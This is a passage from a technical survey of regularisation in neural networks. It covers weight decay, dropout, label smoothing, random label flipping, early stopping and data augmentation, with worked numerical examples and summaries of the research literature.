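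D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, argue that something similar happens without exact scale invariance. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet, with and without weight decay and with large and small initial learning rates. Some runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and hence the same penalised loss, but different test errors. Runs with a large learning rate did better, so a small weight norm cannot be the whole explanation.

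Their own explanation is that, without decay, the weights grow endlessly under cross-entropy. The loss then approaches zero, so the gradients and their random variation fade. Decay stops the growth and keeps the loss above zero, so the variation continues. They conjecture that this variation acts like a penalty on how strongly the predictions react to small changes in the weights. Measurements support this, since networks trained with a larger product ηλ were less sensitive, and on the small ImageNet the test error was lowest when ηλ was about 0.005.

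Weight decay at ordinary strengths does little to stop networks from fitting random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly with weight decay, but AlexNet did not. D'Angelo and colleagues found that ResNet18 with weight decay still reached zero training error on correct labels, and its test error improved. Van Laarhoven's argument may explain why a normalised network can still memorise, but a weak penalty is the likelier explanation for the fully connected networks.

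### Weight decay in language models

Language models often see most of their training text only once, so they have little opportunity to overfit. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights in this way and found almost no generalisation gap, even without weight decay. Decay of 0.1 or 0.3 still lowered the final training loss. They then trained without decay, changing the learning rate over time so that the effective rate, η/‖w‖ under Adam, matched that of the runs with decay. This reproduced the whole loss curve. A squared penalty lowered the loss as well as AdamW did, so the improvement did not depend on separating decay from Adam's scaling here.

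The match held only with 32-bit numbers. The matched run without decay diverged in bfloat16, the format developers usually train in, which keeps 7 bits of each number's fraction instead of 23. At a learning rate of 0.001 and with longer passages of text, all three runs without decay diverged, and decay prevented this. However, *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) found that stronger decay led to more frequent loss spikes in transformers with five different arrangements of normalisation layers.

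D'Angelo and colleagues write in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but soften this to "seldom" in their conclusion. The softer wording fits later results better. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), removing decay badly worsened the validation loss of an ordinary language model trained on the same billion tokens (short pieces of text) 96 times. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) report that stronger decay in the main training run reduced overfitting and made later fine-tuning for particular tasks more effective, sometimes even when the model scored worse before fine-tuning. Neither result shows whether decay worked by limiting the weights or by changing the effective learning rate.

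### Dropout

Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step. It multiplies the output of each unit in a chosen layer by its own random number, which is 0 with probability δ and 1/(1 − δ) otherwise. The rest of the step is unchanged. On new inputs, the network uses all its units without multipliers. The factor 1/(1 − δ) keeps each unit's average output the same in training as in use. *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) mentions a common interpretation, in which dropout trains a huge collection of smaller networks that share their weights, but adds that a theoretical justification "remains elusive".

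For linear regression with dropout on the inputs, the effect has an exact form. Let z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … be the prediction without dropout. Each multiplier has mean 1 and variance δ/(1 − δ), so the squared error, averaged over the random draws, is

(y − z)² + [δ/(1 − δ)] × (w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + …)

Dropout adds a squared penalty on each weight, scaled by the squared size of its input. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, note that this amounts to ridge regression after scaling every input to the same size.

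The scaling makes dropout behave differently from ordinary ridge regression. If the inputs are uncorrelated, v cancels out, and dropout multiplies every least-squares weight by 1 − δ, regardless of the input's strength. With δ = 0.5, the error in the weak direction discussed earlier falls from 1 to 0.5, as it does under the best ridge penalty. The error in the strong direction rises from 0.1 to 0.275.

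Dropout shrinks a prediction less when many inputs carry the same signal. Suppose k inputs all equal 1 and the label is 4. With δ = 0.5, the best weights under dropout are equal, and they predict 4k/(k + 1). This is 2 with one input, 2.67 with two and 3.64 with ten. If the network put a weight of 4 on a single input, its prediction would be wrong whenever that input was dropped. Spreading the weight over many inputs makes it rare to lose the whole signal at once. Dropout therefore encourages a network to spread what it learns across units.

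The same formula suggests why dropout often fails to prevent memorisation. If an example has 100 features that no other example shares, a model trained with dropout can spread a wrong label across them and still reproduce 99 per cent of it on average.

With logistic regression, which predicts the probability p of one of two classes, Wager and colleagues obtain an approximate penalty for each weight wⱼ:

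½ × [δ/(1 − δ)] × wⱼ² × sum over the examples of p(1 − p)xⱼ²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the predicted probability p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The penalty on a weight is therefore small if its input is usually zero and the model's predictions are confident whenever the input is present, as with a word that appears in few film reviews but almost always in favourable ones. An ordinary squared penalty depends only on the weight's size.

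Wager and colleagues tested this with 50 useful inputs, each present in 4 per cent of examples, among 1,000 useless inputs that were always present. With 75 training examples, dropout correctly classified 73 per cent of the test examples that contained a useful input, compared with 66 per cent for a squared penalty. Over all test examples, the figures were 55 and 53 per cent. The dropout penalty doesn't involve the labels, so they could also estimate it from unlabelled documents, which further improved the results on film reviews. The approximation understates the true penalty for very confident predictions.

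In deep networks, dropout adds a penalty to the average loss, but it also regularises through the randomness in each update, much as small batches do. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) separated the two effects in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*. They derived a formula for each, and training with both formulas could replace dropout.

Evidence is mixed on whether dropout stops networks from fitting random labels. Arpit and colleagues tuned dropout and other regularisers so that they hindered the fitting of noise without reducing accuracy, but dropout did not stop the ImageNet network from fitting most of its random labels. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), networks trained with standard dropout could still overfit the wrong labels when 10 per cent of the labels were random. The paper proposes a variant that assigns a fixed group of units to each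 training example, in addition to the units that all examples share. Switching off the assigned units after training removes much of what the network memorised.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the targets instead of the weights. With K classes and a smoothing strength α, the target for the labelled class becomes 1 − α + α/K, and the target for every other class becomes α/K. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the labelled class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which introduced the method, describes this as replacing the label, with probability α, by one drawn at random from all the classes.

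With ordinary targets, cross-entropy keeps falling however large the logit for the labelled class grows. With smoothed targets, the loss is lowest when the labelled class has a probability of 0.91 and each other class has 0.01. The labelled class's logit then exceeds the others by ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, and increasing it further raises the loss.

Label smoothing doesn't correct wrong labels. If an annotator labels a cat photograph "dog", the smoothed target is 0.91 for dog and 0.01 for every other class, including cat. If 20 of 100 similar cats carry that label and the network predicts the same for all of them, the best prediction is 0.73 for cat and 0.19 for dog, instead of 0.8 and 0.2, so the network still chooses "cat". To memorise the 20 wrong labels, it has to tell those photographs apart, but it needs an output gap of only 4.5 to fit them fully. Smoothing therefore makes memorisation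 less extreme but doesn't prevent it. A network that can fit arbitrary targets can also fit smoothed random labels, although its training loss then stops at 0.50 instead of approaching zero.

Label smoothing cannot change which class a linear model predicts if the model has a constant term and is trained with squared error. Least-squares predictions are weighted sums of the labels, so with ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, every class score becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.01. Any gain in accuracy has to come from the cross-entropy loss or from features that the network learns.

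In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019), smoothing with α = 0.1 barely changed the accuracy of image classifiers. Accuracy went from 86.8 to 86.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 72.1 to 72.7 on CIFAR-100, and it stayed at 80.9 on ImageNet. Smoothing had a larger effect on calibration. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80 per cent of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8. On CIFAR-100, smoothing with α = 0.05 cut the average difference between confidence and accuracy from 0.150 to 0.024. Training without smoothing and rescaling the network's outputs afterwards worked about as well, cutting the difference to 0.021.

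Label smoothing also discards information about how examples resemble other classes. Müller and colleagues plotted the activity in the last hidden layer and found that smoothing packs the examples of each class into a tight cluster, equally far from all other clusters. The outputs of a network trained without smoothing show which cats look a little like dogs, and smoothing largely erases these differences. This matters in distillation, where a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". On MNIST, a teacher trained with smoothing had an error rate of 0.59 per cent, against 0.67 per cent for one trained with dropout. But its student had an error rate of 0.91 per cent, against 0.74 per cent for the other student. *Label Smoothing++* (2025) proposes a variant that keeps the clusters tight while preserving the distances between classes.

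The effect of label smoothing on data with wrong labels seems to depend on how many labels are wrong. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) cites Lukasik and colleagues, who found that smoothing partly corrects label noise, and Jiaheng Wei and colleagues, who found that it can hurt when much of the data is mislabelled, because it flattens the predicted probabilities too far. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) derives an optimal smoothing strength for noisy labels but leaves open whether smoothing should help when all labels are correct.

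### Flipping labels during training

Label smoothing averages over random label changes. Another method changes some labels at random, with a new draw at every training step, so the network has no fixed wrong label to memorise. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports that both methods make the last hidden layer sparser on MNIST, with most units responding mainly to one digit, and that random changes make it sparser than smoothing does.

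Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* that randomly flipping labels during training can help when the signal in the inputs is weak. At each step, the algorithm flips each label with a small probability, then restores the original labels before the next step. Each input consists of a signal patch and a random patch, as in the two-patch theory of feature learning described earlier. Here, however, every label in the data is correct, so the risk is that the network memorises the random patches instead of learning the signal.

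The group's simulation used 200 training examples, in which the signal had a squared length of 4 and each random patch about 500. Summed over all the examples, the signal comes to 800, about 1.6 times the figure for a single random patch. In the earlier simulation, the ratio was 16 to 1.

In this setting, ordinary gradient descent drives the training loss close to zero by memorising the random patches, and Huang and colleagues prove that its test error is at least 0.24. With random flips, the training loss stays well above zero, but the test error is close to zero if the inputs have enough dimensions.

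Memorisation stops growing when the effects of flipped and unflipped labels balance. Let z be the output in favour of the true label. Under the logistic loss, an unflipped label pushes z up with strength 1/(1 + e^z), and a flipped one pushes it down with strength e^z/(1 + e^z). If labels flip 10 per cent of the time, the average effects balance when 0.9 = 0.1e^z, at z ≈ 2.2. The contribution of a memorised patch therefore stays bounded. Huang and colleagues prove that the weight on the signal meanwhile keeps growing until it is large enough to decide the predictions on new inputs.

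When VGG-16, a convolutional network, was trained on part of CIFAR-10 with noise added to the fine detail of the images, random flips gave higher test accuracy than ordinary training. The advantage grew with the amount of noise.

The proof covers a two-layer network with a squared ReLU and requires the number of input dimensions to be at least of order n². For n = 200 examples, that is about 40,000 dimensions, but the simulation showed the effect with 2,000. The method also needs more steps to reach a good test error than ordinary gradient descent needs to fit the training data. It limits how confidently the network fits each label, but at z = 2.2 the network still predicts the label it was given, so nothing in this calculation would stop a network from fitting random labels.

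## Early stopping

Most networks trained with ordinary amounts of weight decay, dropout and label smoothing can still fit wrong labels if training lasts long enough. Early stopping limits the length of training. Gradient descent tends to fit shared patterns before noise, so there is often a period when a network has learned most of the useful patterns and little of the noise. This period is hard to recognise without knowing which labels are wrong.

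### The procedure

The usual method is to hold out a validation set, measure the loss on it after every epoch, and save the weights whenever that loss reaches a new low. Training ends after a set number of epochs, called the patience, without a new low. The final model uses the most recently saved weights rather than those from the last epoch.

Suppose the validation losses are as follows.

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
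|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

With a patience of 1, training stops after epoch 5, because 0.59 is higher than 0.58, and returns the weights from epoch 4. With a patience of 3, training continues past epoch 5, and epoch 6 sets a new low of 0.57, which restarts the count. Epochs 7, 8 and 9 do not improve on it, so training stops after epoch 9 and returns the weights from epoch 6. The longer patience takes nine epochs instead of five and lowers the loss by 0.01. Without the saved weights, the longer run would end with a loss of 0.63, which is worse than the shorter run's.

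The choice of validation metric also affects when training stops. Suppose a network misclassifies a validation image, and further training lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.2 to 0.02. The cross-entropy on that image rises from 1.6 to 3.9, but the error rate doesn't change because the image was already misclassified. A stopping rule based on validation loss can therefore end training while the error rate is still falling.

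Validation curves are usually jagged. Prechelt (1998), in *Early Stopping*, shows one from a small network with 16 local minima before serious overfitting began at about epoch 400. The lowest was at epoch 205. Stopping shortly after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, would have cut the training time to about a seventh and raised the validation error by about 1 per cent.

Prechelt then compared 14 stopping rules on 1,296 training runs. Some rules stop when the validation error is a given percentage above its lowest value so far. With a limit of 2 per cent, the run in the example would continue past epoch 5, where the loss is 1.7 per cent above the low, and stop at epoch 7, where it is 5.3 per cent above. Others check the error every five epochs and stop after several successive rises. The table gives training time and test error relative to the 2 per cent rule. The last column gives the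 share of runs in which each rule found the lowest validation error reached by any of the 14.

| Rule | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successive rises | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| 2 per cent above the low | 1 | 1 | 72% |
| 5 per cent above the low | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| Eight successive rises | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

The slowest rule took more than four times as long as the fastest, and its test error was about 4 per cent lower in relative terms. Prechelt advises using a fast rule unless an improvement of that size is worth the computing time. The networks were small, with at most 32 hidden units, and each problem had between 214 and 7,200 examples. In networks with double descent during training, the test error can rise for thousands of epochs before it falls again, and any practical patience setting would end training before then.

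### What the validation set costs

The lowest validation loss underestimates the loss on new data on average, because taking the minimum favours epochs whose measurements were low by chance. Suppose a classifier's true error rate is 20 per cent at each of ten checks, and the validation set has 1,000 images. A single measurement has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8/1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. If the ten measurements were independent, the lowest would be about 1.9 points too low on average. In practice the measurements are correlated, because the checks use the same images and similar weights. With a correlation of 0.75, the bias is about 1 point.

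The validation error is an unbiased estimate only for an epoch chosen in advance, so the reported error should come from the separate test set. Prechelt describes the validation error as unbiased and so expects the gain at epoch 205 to carry over fully to new data, but the real gain was probably smaller.

Held-out examples are also lost to training. Amari, Murata and colleagues (1995), in *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, calculated the cost for networks with far more examples than weights, using labels that came from a network of the same form. With m weights and t examples, training on everything until convergence gives an average excess loss of m/(2t). Even if we knew the perfect moment to stop, the gain would be no more than the gain from removing half a weight. Finding a good moment with held-out data costs more than this. The best share to hold out is about 1/√(2m), and the excess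 loss is then about

(m/2t) × (1 + √(2/m))

For 100 weights, the best share of the data to hold out for validation is 7 per cent, and the excess loss is then 14 per cent higher than without early stopping.

In simulations with 108 weights, Amari and colleagues' theory held when there were more than about 30 examples per weight. With fewer, early stopping improved predictions considerably. Modern networks are almost always below that threshold. The Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, for example, had about 0.03 examples per weight. The theory's case against stopping therefore doesn't apply to such networks, and neither does its formula for the best share of data to hold out. For a million weights, the formula gives 0.07 per cent, or 35 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which is too few to measure an error rate.

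Prechelt suggests using validation to find roughly how long to train, then retraining from scratch on all the data, including the held-out examples. It is unclear whether the second run should match the first in epochs or in steps. With batches of 100, twenty epochs is 9,000 steps on 45,000 examples but 10,000 steps on all 50,000. There are also no held-out examples left to show whether the retrained network has overfitted.

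Some stopping rules use only the training data. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) proposes one based on local statistics of the gradients, and reports that it works for least squares, logistic regression and neural networks. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2025) proposes another. For each training example, it computes the cosine of the angle between the weights and the change in the weights that would reduce the loss on that example fastest. The cosine is 1 if this change would only scale the weights up, and 0 if it is perpendicular to them. The score for an epoch is the average cosine, divided by a number that is larger when a few examples have extreme values. Low scores suggest that the network is learning details specific to individual examples.

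Hölzl and colleagues compute the score from the last layer only, to save time. For a small vision transformer on ImageNet, this added about 2.5 seconds per epoch, compared with 16 seconds to evaluate a validation set of 1 per cent of the data. They report that choosing the epoch by this score gave test accuracy as good as or better than most validation-based choices on CIFAR-10, a version of CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors, and ImageNet. The theory behind the score assumes that the model can classify the data perfectly, so the support for using it with noisy labels comes from these experiments.

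### Stopping as a penalty

For linear least squares, stopping early has a similar effect to a ridge penalty. Let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. Gradient descent from zero on half the average squared error fits a fraction of about 1 − e^(−vt) of the labels' component along a direction of strength v, while ridge regression with penalty L fits v/(v + L). Setting L = 1/t makes the ridge fraction vt/(1 + vt), and both fractions then rise from 0 towards 1 as vt grows. For example, 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 give t = 10, which corresponds to a penalty of 0.1.

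| vt | Fitted when stopped at t | Fitted by ridge with L = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 91% |

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, turned this resemblance into a bound on the error. The fraction left unfitted is e^(−vt) after stopping and 1/(1 + vt) under ridge. The first is never larger than the second, so stopping never has more bias. The fitted fraction is at most 1.2985 times as large as under ridge, with the greatest difference at vt ≈ 1.8. Variance grows with the square of the fitted fraction, so it is at most 1.2985², or about 1.69, times as large. Both parts of the error obey this limit in every direction, and therefore

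error when stopped at t ≤ 1.69 × error of ridge with L = 1/t

This result holds at every t, for any inputs and any true coefficients, provided that the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus uncorrelated noise of constant variance, and that the steps are very small. It covers the error in the coefficients and the error at the training inputs. For new inputs, Ali and colleagues proved it only on average over true coefficients with no preferred direction.

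Under the same averaging assumption, and with each method at its best setting, the error of early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge regression. The gap can be much smaller in practice. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 inputs, the lowest error at any stopping time was only 0.4 per cent above the lowest ridge error.

The two methods are still not identical. To make ridge fit the same fraction of a direction as stopping does, we would need the penalty

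L = v/(e^(vt) − 1)

which is different for every v. At t = 10 it is 0.095 for a direction of strength 0.01, close to 1/t, but only 0.00005 for a direction of strength 1. A stopped model is therefore like a ridge regression that penalises weak directions and leaves strong ones almost free.

Suppose we want to fit 99 per cent of a direction of strength 1. Ridge regression then also fits 50 per cent of a direction a hundred times weaker, while gradient descent stopped at the same point fits only 4.5 per cent of it. Early stopping therefore works better if the weak directions contain mostly noise. If the true coefficients are about equally large in all directions, ridge works better, because ridge with the best penalty is then optimal. Early stopping is more convenient, since a single run passes through every value of t, whereas ridge needs a separate fit for each L.

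Ali and colleagues leave logistic regression and small random batches to future work. The comparison is even less exact for neural networks, because training changes the features, which also changes the strength of each direction.

### A guarantee for networks with wrong labels

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that, under strong assumptions about the data, a neural network trained with early stopping can predict the true label of every training input even when some of the given labels are wrong. The inputs, all of length 1, form K tight clusters of roughly equal size. All inputs in a cluster have the same true label, although a class can contain several clusters. The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and those of different classes differ by at least δ. Up to a fraction δ/8 of the labels in each cluster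 may be wrong.

The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. Gradient descent on the squared loss trains only the weights into the hidden units. When the cluster centres are well separated, the network needs between about K² and K⁴ hidden units, up to constants. This number doesn't depend on the number of examples. The clusters must also be tighter when there are more of them, with a radius of at most about δ/K² even when the centres are well separated.

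Under these conditions, after at most on the order of K steps, the network correctly classifies every input within the cluster radius of a centre, including the mislabelled training inputs. With two classes labelled −1 and 1, δ is 2, so the theorem holds with up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster wrong. With ten equally spaced classes, δ is 2/9 and the limit falls to 2.8 per cent.

The proof relies on the same mechanism as the example of the 100 cats. Inputs in a cluster share strong directions, which carry the true labels, while the wrong labels lie mostly in weak ones. Li and colleagues also show that if two inputs are a distance r apart, the weights of a randomly initialised network must move by at least a constant times δ/r to make the outputs differ by δ. Fitting one wrong label in a tight cluster therefore requires moving the weights a long way, whereas the distance needed to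 fit the true labels grows only as √K. Stopping early keeps the weights near their starting point, and Li and colleagues suggest that a penalty on the distance from that point could do the same.

In experiments that went well beyond the theorem, they trained a four-layer network with 4.8 million weights on 50,000 MNIST digits, replacing various shares of the labels with random ones. After a few epochs the network's test accuracy was high, and with half the labels randomised it gave the true class for close to 100 per cent of the training images. After 200 epochs it fitted nearly all the corrupted labels and classified new digits poorly.

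CIFAR-10 also fits the assumption that few directions matter. For 10,000 images of aeroplanes and cars, only 10 to 20 directions had a singular value (the square root of the eigenvalue used here to measure strength) above a tenth of the largest. But a practitioner can't use the theorem to decide when to stop, because the right number of steps depends on unknown constants and on the clusters.

### Networks that did not need stopping

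Boncoraglio and Zdeborová use the October 2026 experiments on cats, dogs and cars described earlier to challenge the idea that networks need early stopping whenever many labels are random. They trained on a fixed set of 7,000 images, 20 per cent of which were cars with random labels that stayed the same throughout training. They tracked the error on 2,000 new cats and dogs, and the share of training cars that the network did not yet classify according to their random labels.

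The experiments compared six kinds of convolutional network, each at three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trained weights per image. One kind had fixed random filters and trained only its output weights. The others were fully trained and had two, four, six, 16 or 28 layers. The 16- and 28-layer networks were residual networks, in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past later layers. Training ran for 1,500 epochs with the squared loss and without weight decay or data augmentation. The results are averages over about 30 random starts.

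With fixed features, the test error eventually rose as the network fitted the cars, as it did in the smaller and shallower trained networks. The larger, deeper trained networks had their lowest test error after fitting every car, so stopping them earlier would have given no visible benefit.

If anything, the comparison is biased in favour of early stopping, because Boncoraglio and Zdeborová used the test error to choose when to stop, which no practitioner could do. However, the networks had only classified every car correctly. Their training loss was still above zero and falling slowly at the end, so they had not interpolated in the strict sense.

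Random labels on cars might be harmless because the test set contains no cars. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore ran a more demanding test, replacing the cars with 1,400 randomly labelled cats and dogs. About half of the random labels were correct by chance, so about 10 per cent of the training labels were wrong. The deeper networks with about 10 or 100 weights per image again reached their lowest average test error after fitting all the random labels, but the result was less clean than with cars. Test error later rose less than it did with fixed features or two layers, although some of the deep networks still had a visible gap between their best and final error.

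Another control used a more typical training recipe, with cross-entropy, random crops and flips, and a learning rate that rose briefly and then decayed. The networks had about 2.7 million weights and were trained on 6,144 images. All five architectures fitted every random label, whether on cars or on cats and dogs, and their test error stayed close to its lowest value. Most of these runs lasted well over 1,000 epochs.

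Changing the learning rate, batch size or optimiser, including a switch to Adam, did not alter the contrast between deep and shallow networks. In experiments on a 16-layer residual network with 1,536 to 9,216 images and up to 80 per cent random labels, the test error settled at very different levels but never rose much once the network had fitted the random labels.

### A threshold set by the share of random labels

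Boncoraglio and Zdeborová solve their kernel model exactly, which gives a precise condition for when early stopping helps. The inputs are random points on a sphere in d dimensions, and each true label is the sign of a linear function of the input. A fraction ε of the training labels is random. The number of examples n and the dimension d both grow, with n/d fixed. In this limit, the kernel matrix behaves like the sum of a linear part, which lets the model learn the rule, and a constant on the diagonal, which lets it fit each example separately. Let D be the ratio of the diagonal part to the linear part.

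As explained earlier, a constant on the diagonal acts on new predictions like a ridge penalty. Once the model has fitted every label, it predicts as linear ridge regression would with a total penalty of D. The best total penalty is the ratio of noise to signal. A linear function can account for a share a² = (2/π)(1 − ε)² of the variance of the labels, and the rest behaves as noise, so the best value is

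D* = (1 − a²)/a² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1

If D is below D*, the model has too little built-in penalty, so its test error eventually rises and stopping early helps. If D is equal to or above D*, the penalty is sufficient, and the test error falls until the model has fitted every label exactly. D* depends only on the share of random labels, not on the number of examples per dimension or the size of the starting values.

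| Share of random labels | D* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.94 |
| 20% | 1.45 |
| 50% | 5.28 |

For one of their example kernels, with D = 1.89, training to the end works best when fewer than about 26 per cent of the labels are random. Above that level, stopping early helps, but by only a few tenths of a percentage point over the range they mapped. In other simulations, with different kernels and starting values, late training did substantial harm.

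A kernel with D equal to D* reaches the lowest test error of any kernel in this family at any training time, but only when it has fitted every random label. A kernel with a smaller D can match that error with a ridge penalty that makes up the difference, but not by stopping early, because stopping shrinks the directions in different proportions.

With 10 per cent random labels and 1.5 examples per dimension, their formula gives even the best kernel an error of about 25 per cent on new inputs with true labels. A kernel that never needs stopping can still perform poorly, since any D above D* shrinks the useful signal too much. In their tests with Gaussian kernels on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images, some widths clearly benefited from stopping and others hardly at all, and the final errors differed widely between widths.

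The threshold applies when the true rule has no preferred direction among the inputs. It can move if the rule follows the strongest directions, as it often seems to in real data.

### Why the experiments disagree

Several earlier experiments, including Li and colleagues' MNIST runs, found that networks do better when stopped early. In Mallinar and colleagues' experiments, networks stopped early showed nearly benign overfitting, while the same networks trained to interpolation did not. The table compares both sets of results with the 2026 experiments.

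| | MNIST digits | House numbers, zeros and ones | Cats, dogs and cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | Increasing numbers | 7,000 |
| Noise | Random labels on the classes tested | Flipped labels on the classes tested | 20% random labels, mainly on a class not tested |
| Network | 4 layers, 4.8 million weights | 28 layers, very wide | Up to 28 layers and 0.7 million weights |
| Comparison | A few epochs against 200 | Cross-validated stopping against interpolation | Lowest test error against final test error |
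| Benefit of stopping | Large | Grows with the data | Almost none in large, deep networks |

Model size alone cannot explain the difference. Mallinar and colleagues' wide network had far more weights than any network in the 2026 experiments, and the MNIST network had more than most of them. Depth may contribute, since the MNIST network had only four layers, but the house-number network had 28.

The difficulty of the task seems a better explanation. Telling zeros from ones is easy, so a network with plenty of data makes almost no mistakes except those that come from fitting noise, and stopping early can remove most of them. Telling cats from dogs with 5,600 correctly labelled images is hard, and much of the error comes from having too few examples. A network that keeps learning useful features while it memorises may gain as much as it loses. This would also fit the house-number result, in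 which the advantage of stopping became clear as the training set grew. The 2026 experiments used at most 9,216 images, so they provide little evidence about larger training sets.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová limit their hypothesis to large, deep image networks with competitive test performance, but some earlier results are still hard to reconcile with it. In the 2016 experiments on ImageNet, the Inception network trained with weight decay but no augmentation ended about 5 points below its best test accuracy, with no added label noise. That network was arguably not competitive, since augmentation and dropout raised its final accuracy by about 11 points. Stephenson and Lee's wider ResNets on CIFAR-10 also had their lowest test error early in training at the higher noise levels, although at most 10 per cent of the labels were random.

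The choice of measure also matters. The 2026 experiments tracked the error rate, whereas Kubo and colleagues reported a rise in test loss that lasted thousands of epochs. Test loss can rise without a rise in the error rate if the network becomes more confident in its mistakes. Someone who needs reliable probabilities may therefore want to stop early even when someone who needs only the predicted class has no reason to. Repeating the 2026 experiments on an easy task with tens of thousands of images, and recording both loss and error rate, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the task and how much from the measure.

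## Data augmentation

Data augmentation changes the training examples, whereas early stopping limits how long the network trains on them. Each time an input is used in training, the software applies a random transformation that should not change the correct label. For example, it might shift a photograph of a cat by a few pixels, mirror it or darken it slightly, and keep the label "cat".

A common recipe for CIFAR-10 adds a 4-pixel border to each 32 by 32 image, cuts out a random 32 by 32 square and mirrors it half the time. The square has 9 × 9 possible positions, so each photograph has 162 versions, and a network trains on about 75 of them in 100 epochs. In *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) point out that this amounts to gradient descent on a loss that averages each example's loss over all its versions. In their experiments, crops and flips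 raised the test accuracy of a ResNet18, especially with only half the training data.

### Averaging over a symmetry

Suppose the symmetry is exact, so that a transformed example is precisely as probable as the original. Take any quantity f computed from the data, such as a trained model's prediction, and average it over all transformed versions of the data to get f̄. Chen and colleagues use the identity

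variance of f = variance of f̄ + average variance of f among versions of the same data

Averaging removes the last term without changing the mean of f, so the bias stays the same and the variance can only fall. Ordinary augmentation averages the loss during training rather than the predictions of many trained models, but the same identity applies to the loss and its gradients.

As a simple example from linear regression, let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of the left and right halves of a picture, independent and with variance 1, and let the label be x₁ + x₂ plus noise of variance 1. Least squares on n pictures estimates two weights, and its excess error is about 2/n. Mirroring a picture swaps x₁ and x₂, so adding a mirrored copy of every picture makes the data symmetric between left and right. The two fitted weights are then always equal, which leaves one number to estimate and reduces the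 excess error to about 1/n.

If the symmetry is only approximate, with true weights of 1.1 and 0.9, the augmented fit still makes the weights equal, which adds a squared bias of 0.02. Its excess error is about 1/n + 0.02, so augmentation helps with fewer than 50 pictures and hurts with more. With 20 pictures, the error is about 0.07 with augmentation and 0.10 without. With 200, it is about 0.025 with augmentation and 0.010 without. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off, in which the bias depends on how far the transformed data are from the originals. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) likewise finds competing effects on test error in models that train only their last layer.

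### Why memorising takes longer

Augmentation also slows the fitting of wrong labels. In the earlier example of 100 cat photographs, the network fitted the 20 wrong labels through the private part of each photograph's slopes, along directions with eigenvalue 0.01. Suppose that a fifth of the private part, by squared length, survives every transformation, and that the rest is different in each version. With k versions of each photograph, and the loss averaged over them, the eigenvalue for fitting the wrong labels becomes

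0.01 × (1/5 + (4/5)/k)

This is 0.006 for two versions and close to 0.002 for very many. The part common to all cats keeps its eigenvalue of about 1, so the network learns what a cat looks like as fast as before. Its predictions for the mislabelled cats turn negative at about t = 235 instead of t = 47.

Data augmentation gives a practitioner more time to stop training before the network fits wrong labels, but the network still fits them eventually unless the transformations destroy every detail unique to a single example. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's networks, for example, still fitted every random label when trained with crops and flips.

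### Small random noise on the inputs

The simplest transformation adds a little random noise to the input. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that this acts like a penalty on the slope of the learned function. For a single input x, let g(x) be the prediction and δ the added noise, with mean 0 and variance s². If δ is small,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + δg′(x) + ½δ²g″(x)

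We subtract y, square, drop every power of δ above the second, and average over δ. The terms in δ vanish and those in δ² become s²:

average of (g(x + δ) − y)² ≈ (g(x) − y)² + s²g′(x)² + s²(g(x) − y)g″(x)

The last term can be hugely negative, so Bishop warns against using the whole expression directly as a penalty. Near the best fit, however, g(x) is close to the average label, so the errors g(x) − y at similar inputs nearly cancel and the term drops out. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, note that it also vanishes if the model reproduces its training labels exactly. What remains is

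training error + s² × average squared slope

With many inputs, the squared slope is the sum of the squared slopes with respect to each input. A linear model has no curvature, so the result is exact for it, and training it with input noise is ridge regression with L = s².

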